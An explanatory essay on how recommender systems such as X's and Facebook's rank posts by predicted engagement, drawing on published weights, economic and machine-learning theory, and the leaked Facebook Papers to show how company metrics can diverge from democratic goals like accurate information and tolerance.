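# Company metrics and democratic goals in the design of machine-learning systems

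## What do these systems optimise, and what counts as a societal goal?

A recommender system is a program that selects which posts, videos or articles each person sees. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) all depend on one. Companies train and tune these systems on things they can count, such as clicks, time spent, return visits and user ratings. Societies have a stake in these systems because people use the platforms to follow politics, form opinions of their opponents and learn much of what they know before they vote. The companies' metrics leave out these concerns. How far company and societal aims conflict depends on what a company is maximising, which can mean several different things.

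### How a feed is built

*Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023) describes ranking as selecting, filtering, scoring and then ordering items into a list. X is the easiest case to follow, because the company has published its code. Its first release of 2026 laid out the system's structure, but heise online noted in *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* that it left unclear how the system evaluates content. X released the missing numbers on 13 August, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language article on the release.

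The system first gathers candidate posts. One component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another searches everyone else's posts for ones that match the user's history. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked authors. According to the documentation (X, 2026), a neural network next estimates how likely the user is to take each of a range of actions on each post, including liking, replying, reposting, sharing, blocking the author and reporting the post. The system combines these probabilities into one score per post and sorts the posts by score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that walks through the code, reports that a few thousand candidates go in, 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the screen.

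All of these actions are forms of engagement, which means anything a user does to an item, including the time spent looking at it. The formula that combines them is short:

score = sum of (ranking weight × predicted probability of the action)

The whole formula is the ranking objective, or value function. A ranking weight is the number that multiplies one prediction. Three invented posts show how the formula works, using three weights from X's August code: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report.

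| Invented post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photo of her new dog | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.148 |
| A local newspaper's story on the city budget | 0.06 | 0.008 | 0.00001 | 0.068 |
| A stranger's insult aimed at one party's voters | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.0005 | 0.223 |

The insult scores 0.5 × 0.08 + 5 × 0.06 − 234 × 0.0005, or 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.117 = 0.223. It ranks first because people reply to argue with it, even though the dog gets far more likes. X then multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, which lowers the insult's score to 0.167, still above the dog's. If an engineer cuts the reply weight from 5 to 1, the dog scores 0.108, the budget story 0.036 and the insult −0.017. The insult then ranks last, although users' behaviour and the predictions are unchanged.

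*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that each weight multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will act, and that the formula contains no count of past likes or reports. The −234 weight for a report therefore does not mean that one report cancels 468 likes, a misreading that spread soon after the release. Antipov adds that the probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so without a very large weight it would have no effect on the order.

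The weights also change over time. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, calculated that a reply was worth 27 retweets in the formula Twitter published in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* warned at the time that platforms change these numbers often, and in August 2026 a reply was worth five reposts. In X's code, the reply weight rises from 5 to 20 for an original post if the user and the poster follow each other. If the user and the dog owner follow each other, her photo scores 0.298, which is higher than the insult's score.

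The sum can include signals other than engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest public account of which signals companies use. It came out of a day-long workshop with 18 participants, among them staff from seven large platforms. One common signal is a quality score, which rates an item's toxicity or the reliability of its source, for example, and is the same for every viewer. Another comes from item-level surveys, which ask users about a particular post ("Is this post worth your time?"). Few users ever see these questions, so companies train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Five of the seven platforms did this, though one put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at only about 0.2. These surveys collect stated preferences (what people say they want),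 while clicks and viewing time give revealed preferences (what their behaviour suggests they want). Platforms can also use bridging-based ranking, which favours items that people who usually disagree with each other approve of.

### Four things a company can maximise

"Facebook maximises engagement" could be a remark about a company's annual targets or about a line of code. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels.

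| Level | What it governs | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | What the whole firm, or a large team, aims for | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
| Team goal, over 6 to 12 months | Whether a team's changes, taken together, did any good | Difference in views, daily users or quality between ordinary users and a holdout group |
| Launch test, over 1 to 2 weeks | Whether to release one feature | Difference in clicks, views or quality between test groups |
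| Ranking formula | The order of posts in one person's feed | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

A holdout group is a set of users whom the company keeps on an older or simpler version of the system so that it can see the cumulative effect of its changes. Retention, the main concern at the top of the table, is how reliably people come back. Companies usually measure it in daily or monthly active users or in sessions.

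The same change can do badly at one level and well at another. Cunningham and colleagues report that YouTube demoted videos it had labelled as tabloid-like or trashy. Three weeks later, people were watching 0.5% less. By three months, viewing had recovered and was higher than in the holdout group. A manager who looked only at a launch test would probably have cancelled the change, while one with a six-month goal had reason to keep it.

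X's published weights belong to the bottom row. They don't show what X's teams have to achieve to get a feature released, or what its management monitors. The same distinction helps in interpreting a claim by Arcamona and colleagues, several of whom worked on policy at Instagram. They write that Instagram does not aim to keep people on the app as long as possible and tries instead to create "user value", which it gauges from surveys, research and behaviour. That may well be true of the company goal, but a feed can still use a formula based largely on predicted engagement.

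### Why companies rank by predicted engagement

Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023), an essay by the workshop paper's first author, says that managers care most about retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to get it. But nobody can directly observe whether one post made one person come back next month, whereas a click is recorded immediately.

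The evidence that the proxy works comes from comparisons with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. In 2018 Facebook moved a group of users to something close to one. After ten days their time spent had fallen by 3%, and it was still falling in a roughly straight line when the company's analysts wrote up the result. Engagement, on Facebook's in-house measure, dropped by about 20%, and views of political posts by 15%. Twitter ran a much longer comparison. When it introduced its ranked feed in 2016 it kept 1% of users on the chronological one, and a 2022 paper found that this group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. (Meta's experiments around the 2020 US election found larger drops in time spent than the 2018 test had.)

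The 3% and 38% figures measure use, not how many people stopped coming back, and Facebook's analysts did not report the effect on daily users. Public evidence about retention comes from people who have seen the internal numbers. Several platforms told the workshop that users on chronological feeds returned substantially less, and that the effect lasted months or years. Cunningham says engagement ranking raises daily users by 1 to 9% and time spent by 10 to 99%. A company would care more about the increase in daily users, even though it is smaller.

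The comparisons also don't isolate the effect of predicting engagement. The ranked feeds included quality scores and many other terms, and the chronological feeds usually kept some filters and rules for variety. The gap therefore measures the effect of a whole ranking system, of which engagement prediction is the largest part. Still, the direction of the result is hardly in doubt. A company that switched everyone to a chronological feed should expect people to spend less time on it, and some would probably leave.

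### What makes a goal societal

Companies measure engagement, retention and satisfaction one user at a time and add up the results. A goal is societal when such a total doesn't measure it, because the goal concerns how people relate to one another or to institutions they share.

A user who enjoys posts that ridicule the other party's voters might come back daily and give the feed five stars in a survey. If the posts make the user treat those voters worse, the harm falls on the voters, many of whom may never have opened the app. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit to people other than those who made the choice. A false claim about a rival candidate can also create an externality, because readers who believe it may be happy with their feed while an honest candidate loses votes.

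Asking users what they want, instead of tracking what they click, may bring the feed closer to each person's considered wishes, but those wishes are still about that person's own feed. Arcamona and colleagues report the same objection to controls that let users adjust their own ranking. Critics call these controls individualistic and say they may not address societal concerns. Surveys can also ask about more than the respondent's own preferences. Facebook has asked users whether a post is "good for the world", and workshop participants had often found that such questions draw different answers from "Do you like this post?". But the answers are still opinions about the public good, and well-meaning users can be wrong about it.

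The experiments in the middle rows of the table also tend to miss societal effects, because they compare one group of users with another. If a new formula leads newspapers to write angrier headlines, users in both groups see them, so the measured difference between the groups shows little or nothing of the effect. Cunningham and colleagues note that the chronological comparisons captured only effects on viewers, and that many publishers report being sensitive to ranking in ways that experiments on individual users do not detect.

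Misinformation and polarization are the most common worries, and Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) mentions both. The list of democratic goals for these systems usually has four entries. Citizens should be informed accurately and well enough to judge those who govern them. They should tolerate their opponents, accepting that the other side may speak, organise and win. They should be able to trust courts, election offices and the press, at least as far as those institutions deserve it. Elections should be fair, with voters getting correct information about how and when to vote and no candidate winning by deception. These goals can conflict. For example, a true story about a corrupt judge informs citizens but lowers their trust in courts.

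Some societal goals already affect feeds through means other than the weights. Because of Brazilian electoral law, X's code contains a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that removes certain posts from recommendations regardless of their score.

Tolerance has the most convenient measure, affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political party and towards the opposing one. Researchers commonly ask for ratings from 0 to 100, so someone who gives their own party 80 and the other 20 has a gap of 60. Two people can disagree about every policy and still each have a small gap, because the measure captures dislike rather than disagreement. Researchers take the measure from individuals, but it describes an attitude that affects other people. When designers put a measure of this sort, such as a scale of anti-democratic attitudes, into the ranking objective,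 the result is a societal objective function.

### What calling something a trade-off asserts

Suppose a company tries every possible set of weights and, for each, plots the average engagement and the average quality of the posts that users see. The points fill a region. Its outer edge is the Pareto frontier, the set of designs in which one measure can improve only if the other gets worse.

Cunningham derives the shape of this edge from how the properties of posts are correlated. The choice of weights matters little if engaging posts also tend to be good, since every sensible ranking then selects much the same posts. If engaging posts tend to be poor, the results depend heavily on the weights.

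To call two goals a trade-off is then to claim that the present design already lies on the frontier. If it lies inside, some other set of weights would improve both, and the company has simply not found it or not looked. The claim also depends on which company metric is on the axis. In Cunningham's account quality goes with lower engagement but with higher retention. He treats a post's effect on retention as something to estimate from its engagement score e and its quality score q, both on a standard scale:

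expected effect on retention = [(a − cb) × e + (b − ca) × q] ÷ (1 − c²)

Here a is the correlation of engagement with retention, b that of quality with retention, and c that of engagement with quality. With invented values of 0.4, 0.2 and −0.3, the weight on engagement is about 0.51 and the weight on quality about 0.35. A company that cared only about return visits would still give quality about two-thirds of the weight it gives engagement. Facebook's experience fits this. Links to ad-filled pages and headlines that withhold information drew many clicks, but in most cases experiments showed that demoting such posts raised retention.

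Cunningham is less hopeful about abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics, which he groups together as "sensitive" content. He writes that demoting it often reduces retention as well as engagement, so a company would have to give up some of both to benefit the public. The evidence for this is weaker. It comes mostly from unpublished company experiments, he has doubts about the one academic study he cites for it, and the correlation between sensitivity and retention is zero in his appendix.

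Cunningham also shows that better prediction pushes the frontier outwards. If the model behind the three-post example could distinguish an insult from a harsh but fair criticism, engineers could demote the insult and keep the replies that the criticism attracts.

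## Why can a rising company metric leave the public worse off?

A company can raise engagement, retention or even user satisfaction while the public ends up worse off, for at least five reasons. The company's formula may leave out something people care about, or count impulsive behavior as evidence of what they want. The harm may fall on people whose reactions the company never records. Staff may neglect work that nobody measures, and creators may change what they make to suit the ranking. Several of these problems can occur at once, but fixing one often does nothing for the others.

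### Leaving something out of the formula

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when it does harm to optimise a goal that is right as far as it goes but incomplete. In their model a person cares about several attributes of the world and tells a machine to increase only some of them. They assume that:

- the person always prefers more of each attribute;
- resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another;
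- the machine's score rises with every attribute on its list and ignores the rest;
- the machine keeps improving its score until the score is as high as it can go;
- nobody changes the list along the way.

The first theorem is that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the list ends at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were still above that level, the machine could reduce it a little further and use the freed resources to raise its score, so the process would not have settled.

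The gains from that outcome might still outweigh the losses. The second theorem gives the conditions under which they don't. The machine will eventually push the person below any given level of welfare, however low, as long as at least one missing attribute can fall far enough. For this to hold, the set of achievable states that are at least as good as any given level must be compact. Loosely, this means that a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. One way to meet this condition is through diminishing returns, where each extra unit of an attribute does less good, or uses up more resources, than the one before.

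The paper's example is a recommender system whose designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of posts and the well-being of the community. Total welfare is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values cannot add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is the hardest. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the score. The values below are invented, and zero is the lowest possible level.

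| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Machine's score | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with a chronological feed | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout. Total welfare also rises at first, because revenue and engagement quality started so low, but then falls below its starting point. Anyone who checked partway would have concluded that raising the score was improving welfare. The final loss is small only because nothing in this example can fall below zero.

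Most of the assumptions don't hold on real platforms, which usually makes the result less severe. No company optimizes a feed to its theoretical limit, because predictions are imperfect and teams release changes one at a time. Real metrics also reflect some of what the formula leaves out. If a feed becomes unbearable, people stop opening it, so a company that tracks retention has some protection against losses that would make users leave.

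Companies also revise their formulas, as X did between 2023 and 2026. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that revision can protect the person in their model. The list must always contain the attributes that currently do the most good for the resources they use, the machine must waste nothing, and the person must update the list before the world has changed much. In the table, that means switching to diversity and well-being once revenue and engagement quality pass 5. A machine that kept the missing attributes constant would also be safe, but somebody would have to measure community well-being to confirm this.

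In the model, the person who revises the list is also the person whose welfare counts. That assumption fails on a platform, where the company revises the list, and this makes the problem worse. Managers who cared only about revenue and engagement quality would see their score rise from 2 to 14.1 and see no reason to intervene.

### Mistaking impulse for preference

Even a company that wanted only to please its users could fail them, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). They compare such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after noticing that a guest has emptied it, when the guest may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

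Their model follows a user through a feed one post at a time. Each post is worth v on average to the user on reflection, and looking at it costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each post there is a probability q that the user still wants more. Otherwise the user is done and gets nothing from further posts. But each post also has a probability p of setting off an impulse to see one more, and then the user scrolls on regardless. The authors call p the "moreishness" of the content. Two formulas follow:

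expected posts viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

In both expressions, the first term covers the part of the session the user wanted and the second covers the overrun. If the expected benefit is negative, the user doesn't open the app. With invented values of v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the user wants five posts on average, and the results depend on p as follows.

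| Moreishness (p) | Posts viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The company observes only the middle column. As its posts become more moreish, it sees use rise steadily and then collapse when the user works out that the app is no longer worth opening. Use peaks at 15 posts, where p is 10/11 and the benefit is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, if only moreishness varies, the feed with the most engagement leaves the user with no benefit.

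The problem can't be detected from session length alone, because good posts lengthen sessions too. Suppose the company removes all moreishness and instead finds posts that hold the user's interest for longer, so that q rises to 8/9. The user again views nine posts on average, but the benefit is now 18, three times what it was when impulse led the user to view that many.

Impulse isn't always harmful in the model. If moreish posts are also somewhat more valuable, for example if v = 3 + p, the benefit rises from 10 to about 11.5 at p = 0.55 before it falls. Engagement is a good guide when no posts are very moreish and all are worth about the same. It can also mislead without any impulse, as when a long series of instructional videos keeps people watching who needed only one short video.

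These results are for a simplified user, who correctly foresees how much they will get out of a visit and does not build up habits over time. A person who misremembers earlier visits could keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off, which never happens in the model.

### Harm to people outside the data

A company could know exactly how much each user, on reflection, valued every post and still harm the public. In an invented town with 20,000 voters, someone writes a funny post that ridicules the volunteer poll workers by name. Four thousand of the voters read it, and each values the laugh at 5 cents. A dozen volunteers quit over the reaction. On election day, every voter waits ten minutes longer, which costs each of them a dollar's worth of time.

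| Group | Gain from the post | Cost of the longer wait | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 4,000 readers | $0.05 | $1 | −$0.95 |
| Each of the 16,000 other voters | $0 | $1 | −$1 |
| The whole town | $200 | $20,000 | −$19,800 |

Even the readers end up worse off, though none of them made a mistake by reading the post, because anyone who alone had scrolled past it would have missed the laugh and waited just as long. If the company asked whether the post was worth their time, all 4,000 could honestly say yes. If it ran a test that hid the post from half of them, the half who saw it would come out 5 cents ahead of the other half, since both wait in the same line. More accurate predictions of who would enjoy the post would only bring it more readers.

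*Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), a Stanford HAI essay by computer scientists and social scientists, traces this kind of failure to the signals that platforms use. Clicks, surveys and well-being measures all describe individual experience, so an algorithm that optimises them "has no way to reason about societies".

Economists have measured a related effect for whole platforms. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with real incentives that estimated how much TikTok and Instagram were worth to college students. By the standard method, which takes everyone else's use as given, both platforms left students better off. The result turned negative once the estimate included the harm that a platform does to people who stay off it. Some active users would have preferred that the platform did not exist.

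That harm is unrelated to politics, and the study's subjects were college students rather than the general public, so we can't use it to estimate how much feeds harm a democracy. It does show that a group can be worse off with a product even when its members use it heavily and each of them benefits from using it, given what the others do.

### Rewarding staff for what is easy to count

A company also has to get its own employees to pursue its goals. The standard theory of what goes wrong comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They start from the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. (In 1989 a school in South Carolina caught a teacher giving her class the answers to a statewide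 test in order to improve her own rating.)

In the theory an employee divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that the employer can't. The employer can pay a bonus only for the first. If measurement of the first task is exact, the best bonus for an extra hour's worth of it is:

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d

B₁ and B₂ are what an extra hour on the measured task and on the unmeasured task, respectively, are worth to the employer. d is the number of hours that each extra hour on the measured task takes away from the unmeasured task. Suppose an hour spent raising clicks is worth 10 to a company, an hour spent looking for posts with false voting dates is worth 16, and each extra hour on clicks takes half an hour away from looking. The right bonus is then 10 − (0.5 × 16) = 2, but an employer who thought only about clicks would pay 10. If an hour of looking were worth 20, the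 right bonus would be zero. If the two tasks complement each other, d is negative and the bonus should be larger than B₁.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which any bonus backfires. The whole job is worthless without the unmeasured task, and the employee finds an hour on either task equally tiring. Even a tiny bonus for one task then leads the employee to spend every hour on it. The employer does best to pay a fixed salary and tell the employee how to divide the time. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a fair amount of work for salary alone, and the result depends on this. Real employees also have professional pride, so they would probably shift time towards the measured work but rarely abandon the unmeasured task completely.

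Cunningham describes such a drift at platforms. Companies often give teams targets for short-term engagement, he writes, mainly because it is easier to measure than retention. He gives a similar reason why platforms have been slow to improve the quality of what they show. Predicting engagement is a well-defined technical problem that engineers have had success with, whereas quality is open-ended and hard to validate, and some engineers consider it paternalistic to judge quality at all. This is one insider's account, but it matches what the theory predicts.

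This problem resembles that of the incomplete formula, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper on the dangers of AI with badly specified goals, links the two. But they need separate remedies. If engineers' promotions depended on clicks, an accuracy term they added to the ranking formula would soon be out of date.

One remedy that Holmstrom and Milgrom derive is to give the easily measured tasks to one employee and the rest to another, whose pay depends less on measured results. A platform could make one team responsible for clicks and another for election information. But both teams would still be editing the same feed, and someone would have to choose between their proposals. If that choice is based on two-week launch tests, the team whose results are easier to measure will usually win.

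### Changing what people make

In the examples so far, the company chooses from a fixed supply of posts. But people can see which of their posts the ranking rewards, and as they learn what spreads, the supply available to everyone gradually shifts. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that research has neglected this effect and concentrated on whether a ranked feed changes the person looking at it.

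In an invented example, a hundred people post about a town's politics, 20 angrily and 80 calmly, and the feed shows each angry post to twice as many people as each calm one. Angry posts then get a third of all views. If each year's posters imitate what they saw the year before, a third of them will be angry in the second year, and angry posts will get half of all views. Half the posters will then be angry in the third year, two-thirds in the fourth, and four-fifths in the fifth, even though users' tastes and the ranking weights have not changed.

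If researchers compared the ranked feed with a chronological one in the fifth year, they would find that angry posts make up 89% of the first and 80% of the second, a difference of nine points. In the first year, they would have found a difference of 13 points. The measured effect has shrunk even though ranking has raised the share of angry posts in the chronological feed by 60 points. Clementson has this kind of mismatch in mind when he writes that mixed results on short-term persuasion can coexist with serious risks to the supply of information.

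Cunningham imagines two types of publisher. Honest publishers pick their most clickable headlines from among the true ones, while dishonest publishers have more room to adapt because they pick from all possible headlines, true or false. The most clickable headlines will then be false more often than average, even after readers learn to be suspicious. In his formal version, headlines below a certain level of appeal are all true, those with twice that appeal are true half the time, and those with four times that appeal are true a quarter of the time. At each level, dishonest publishers keep adding false headlines until readers are so wary that the extra appeal gains nothing.

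Clementson's article is a commentary, and the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The example above assumes that everyone imitates whatever gets seen, but Cunningham points out that most people who post do it for pleasure and earn nothing from it, so many of them may not care about reach. Professionals are more likely to adapt. Cunningham cites leaked Facebook analyses from 2019, which found that troll farms ran a substantial share of the top pages, mostly by reposting material that had already drawn high engagement. Political parties also changed what they posted after Facebook altered its formula in 2018. Munger, a social scientist who writes the newsletter *Never Met a Science*, goes further than most and considers the influence of audience feedback on producers by far the largest effect of social media.

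### The companies' reply

Arcamona and colleagues, whose 2023 article defends Instagram's approach, reject the premise that companies pursue engagement at society's expense. They argue that a company has to keep its platform healthy if it wants it to last. Instagram succeeds only if users have good experiences and advertisers choose to buy space, so it gains by demoting posts that would put off either group. Their main example is clickbait, which users click on but later say in surveys wasn't worthwhile. Instagram uses those surveys to correct its ranking. It also keeps some sensational or misleading posts out of its recommendations, however much engagement they would attract.

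Three of the four authors worked for Meta, which owns Instagram and helps fund Lawfare, the site that published the article. Still, people with less reason to defend the company report similar things. Cunningham writes that YouTube lost clicks but gained retention after it switched in 2012 from maximising clicks to maximising viewing time.

When a company's metric omits something that users notice and would leave over, such as clickbait, spam or scams, the company suffers and has every reason to correct the metric. It has no such reason to add an attribute whose loss doesn't hurt the company, so that attribute stays out.

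It also partly addresses the problem of impulse. In the earlier table everyone's time was equally valuable, so nobody left until moreishness passed 10/11. Kleinberg and colleagues note that when people's alternatives differ, a fall in the number of visitors gives an early warning. With the same values of v and q, a feed without moreishness attracts anyone whose time is worth less than 3 per post. At p = 0.8 the limit falls to about 1.7, and at 0.9 to about 1.1. Sessions get longer while people with better things to do leave, and a company that tracks daily users would notice. Surveys about time users regret spending would also help. But a company can keep its users without serving them well, because someone who gets a benefit of 1 from a feed that could have provided 10 still comes back.

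The reply largely doesn't apply to externalities. The readers in the invented town liked the post about the poll workers and will open the app again tomorrow. Some harm to outsiders does affect the company, through pressure from advertisers, regulators, journalists and its own employees. Cunningham estimates that moderation often makes up around 5% of platforms' costs but typically changes retention by around 0.1% or less, so platforms respond to more than user numbers. But these pressures depend on publicity, and few advertisers would connect a ten-minute wait at a polling place with a joke in a feed.

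The argument also doesn't address staff incentives, because it concerns what is good for the company as a whole. Managers can understand the company's long-run interest and still promote the engineer who raised clicks this quarter. They have a commercial reason to fix this, for example by judging teams on six-month comparisons with a holdout group. That would bring employees closer to the company's goals, but it would help the public only where those goals already match the public's interest.

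Arcamona and colleagues concede that ranking can influence what gets created, and they list sensational and poor-quality posts among the risks of relying too heavily on engagement. In Cunningham's model of publishers, readers get more out of clicking once the false stories are gone, so a far-sighted company would want to discourage false headlines. But it would have no such motive to reverse the drift towards anger in the town of a hundred posters if angry posts kept people coming back.

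## How did Facebook handle the conflict in practice?

Facebook is the best-documented case of a company weighing its own metrics against public concerns. In 2021 Frances Haugen, who had worked on its civic integrity team, leaked more than 1,300 internal documents, which Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, describe as a mix of research reports, proposals, presentations and employee conversations. Later press reports and the company's own announcements continue the story. (The company renamed itself Meta in late 2021 and kept Facebook as the name of the platform.)

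### The 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, changed his product managers' goal from helping people find relevant content to getting them to interact more with friends and family. He cited research that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and he predicted that time spent on Facebook would fall. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found a second motive in the leaked documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, users had for years been writing fewer posts of their own, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

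Facebook measured the new goal with a metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, which gave points for what people did with a post. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a "significant" comment earned 30. CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* cites another leaked document, in which an ordinary comment earned 15 points and only a comment with a photo, video or link earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

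That year a post by the publisher BuzzFeed about things that almost all white people are guilty of saying drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the comments came from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. At five points a share and 15 a comment, the post earned 305,000 points, the same as it would have earned from 305,000 likes.

Facebook used its "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) metric at three of the four levels at which a company can maximise something. Product managers used it to express their goal, it shaped the ranking formula, and executives checked proposed changes against it before launch. A post that started fights therefore looked like a success at all three levels.

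The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly. Tests in August 2018 generally showed more people using Facebook each day. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

Publishers and political parties adapted to the new formula, which is the shift in supply that Clementson describes. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, wrote to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had increased its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%, by its own estimate, because of the formula. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European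 parties said they had even shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

These accounts come from the complainants, who may have had reasons to blame the algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and political parties may have wanted an excuse for their own negative campaigning. Still, the parties complained to the company rather than to the press, and parties in quite different political systems described the same incentive.

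Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that as posts approach the limit of what the rules allow, people engage with them more on average, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Cunningham and colleagues cite the remark as evidence that engagement and quality often conflict. According to Zuckerberg, the pattern appears wherever the company draws the line, so stricter rules would not remove it.

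### Repairing the formula

Facebook's integrity staff, whose job was to improve the quality of what people saw, spent the next two years proposing repairs. The weight on the angry emoji took until 2020 to fix. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, give the sequence:

- In 2017 every emoji reaction counted as much as five likes.
- In 2018 Facebook cut this to four.
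- In 2019 data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on toxic posts, misinformation and low-quality news. Staff proposed different weights for different emotions, and the company dropped the idea at the last minute.
- In 2020 Facebook cut all reactions to 1.5 likes. In September it set anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

After the last step users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and they were as active as before.

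Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the story makes Facebook look as if it had set out to reward anger, when it had given all five new reactions the same weight. The objection is fair about Facebook's intentions. The click counts also suggest that anger was a small part of the formula. According to a 2020 document, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points each, "angry" would have supplied about 2 billion points a week and "love" 55 billion. Anger could have had a large effect only on posts that attracted a lot of it, and its small share of the total may explain why the company lost nothing by removing it.

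Reshares were harder to deal with. A part of the formula called "downstream MSI" raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. Facebook weakened this term for political and health posts in the spring of 2020, after early tests showed that the change reduced the spread of false content. In April Anna Stepanov, who led the team, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. She wrote in a memo that he was open to testing this, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

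Zuckerberg's condition for launch tests protected a proxy measure. Comments on viral posts could fall without reducing the number of people who came back to Facebook. Staff were used to such conditions. An undated Facebook planning document proposes the same extension, on the grounds that the system for recognising political posts missed many of them in countries the company considered at risk. The plan was to measure the effect on misinformation and inflammatory posts, and also on "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions".

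Some of the existing fixes also failed because of how posts were scored. When Facebook's systems classified a post as bad, they could cut its score in half. The average post scored a few hundred, so this was usually enough to move it far down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion, which was high enough to put them at the top of the feed even after halving.

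### The "bad for the world" experiment

In 2020 Facebook staff tested what the company would lose by showing people fewer posts that users considered harmful. They first asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts with very high reach, especially those in the top 1 or 2%, were more likely than average to be rated bad. The team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and the ranking system demoted those posts.

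Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, quote the team's summary: "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions." Executives closely watched sessions, the number of times users opened Facebook. The team then tried a weaker demotion that covered a larger set of posts. More of the objectionable material stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent no longer fell, and the company approved this version.

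An invented example suggests why a weaker demotion can reduce engagement so much less. Two bad posts have predicted engagement scores of 100 and 75, and the best harmless replacements score 70 each. If the company halves the bad posts' scores, both disappear and the feed loses 35 points of predicted engagement. If it cuts them by a fifth, the first still scores 80 and stays, while the second drops to 60 and disappears, so the feed loses only 5 points. But the bad post that remains is the more engaging one, which is likely to reach more people.

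Here the company was protecting retention and not just clicks. The result supports Cunningham's view that demoting divisive content can reduce visits as well as engagement. The support is weak, though, because Roose and colleagues don't say how large the drop was or how long the test ran. Short tests can mislead here, because users to whom Facebook gave fewer quality terms were more active after a month but less active after two years.

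### Reliable news after the 2020 election

Facebook also gave news publishers "news ecosystem quality" (NEQ) scores, which drew on signals about the quality of their journalism and normally had little influence on the feed. A few days after the November 2020 US presidential election, false claims about discarded and miscounted ballots were among the most popular news stories on the platform. Zuckerberg agreed to give NEQ more weight. Employees told Roose and colleagues that CNN, *The New York Times* and NPR became much more visible, while highly partisan pages such as Breitbart on the right and Occupy Democrats on the left became less visible.

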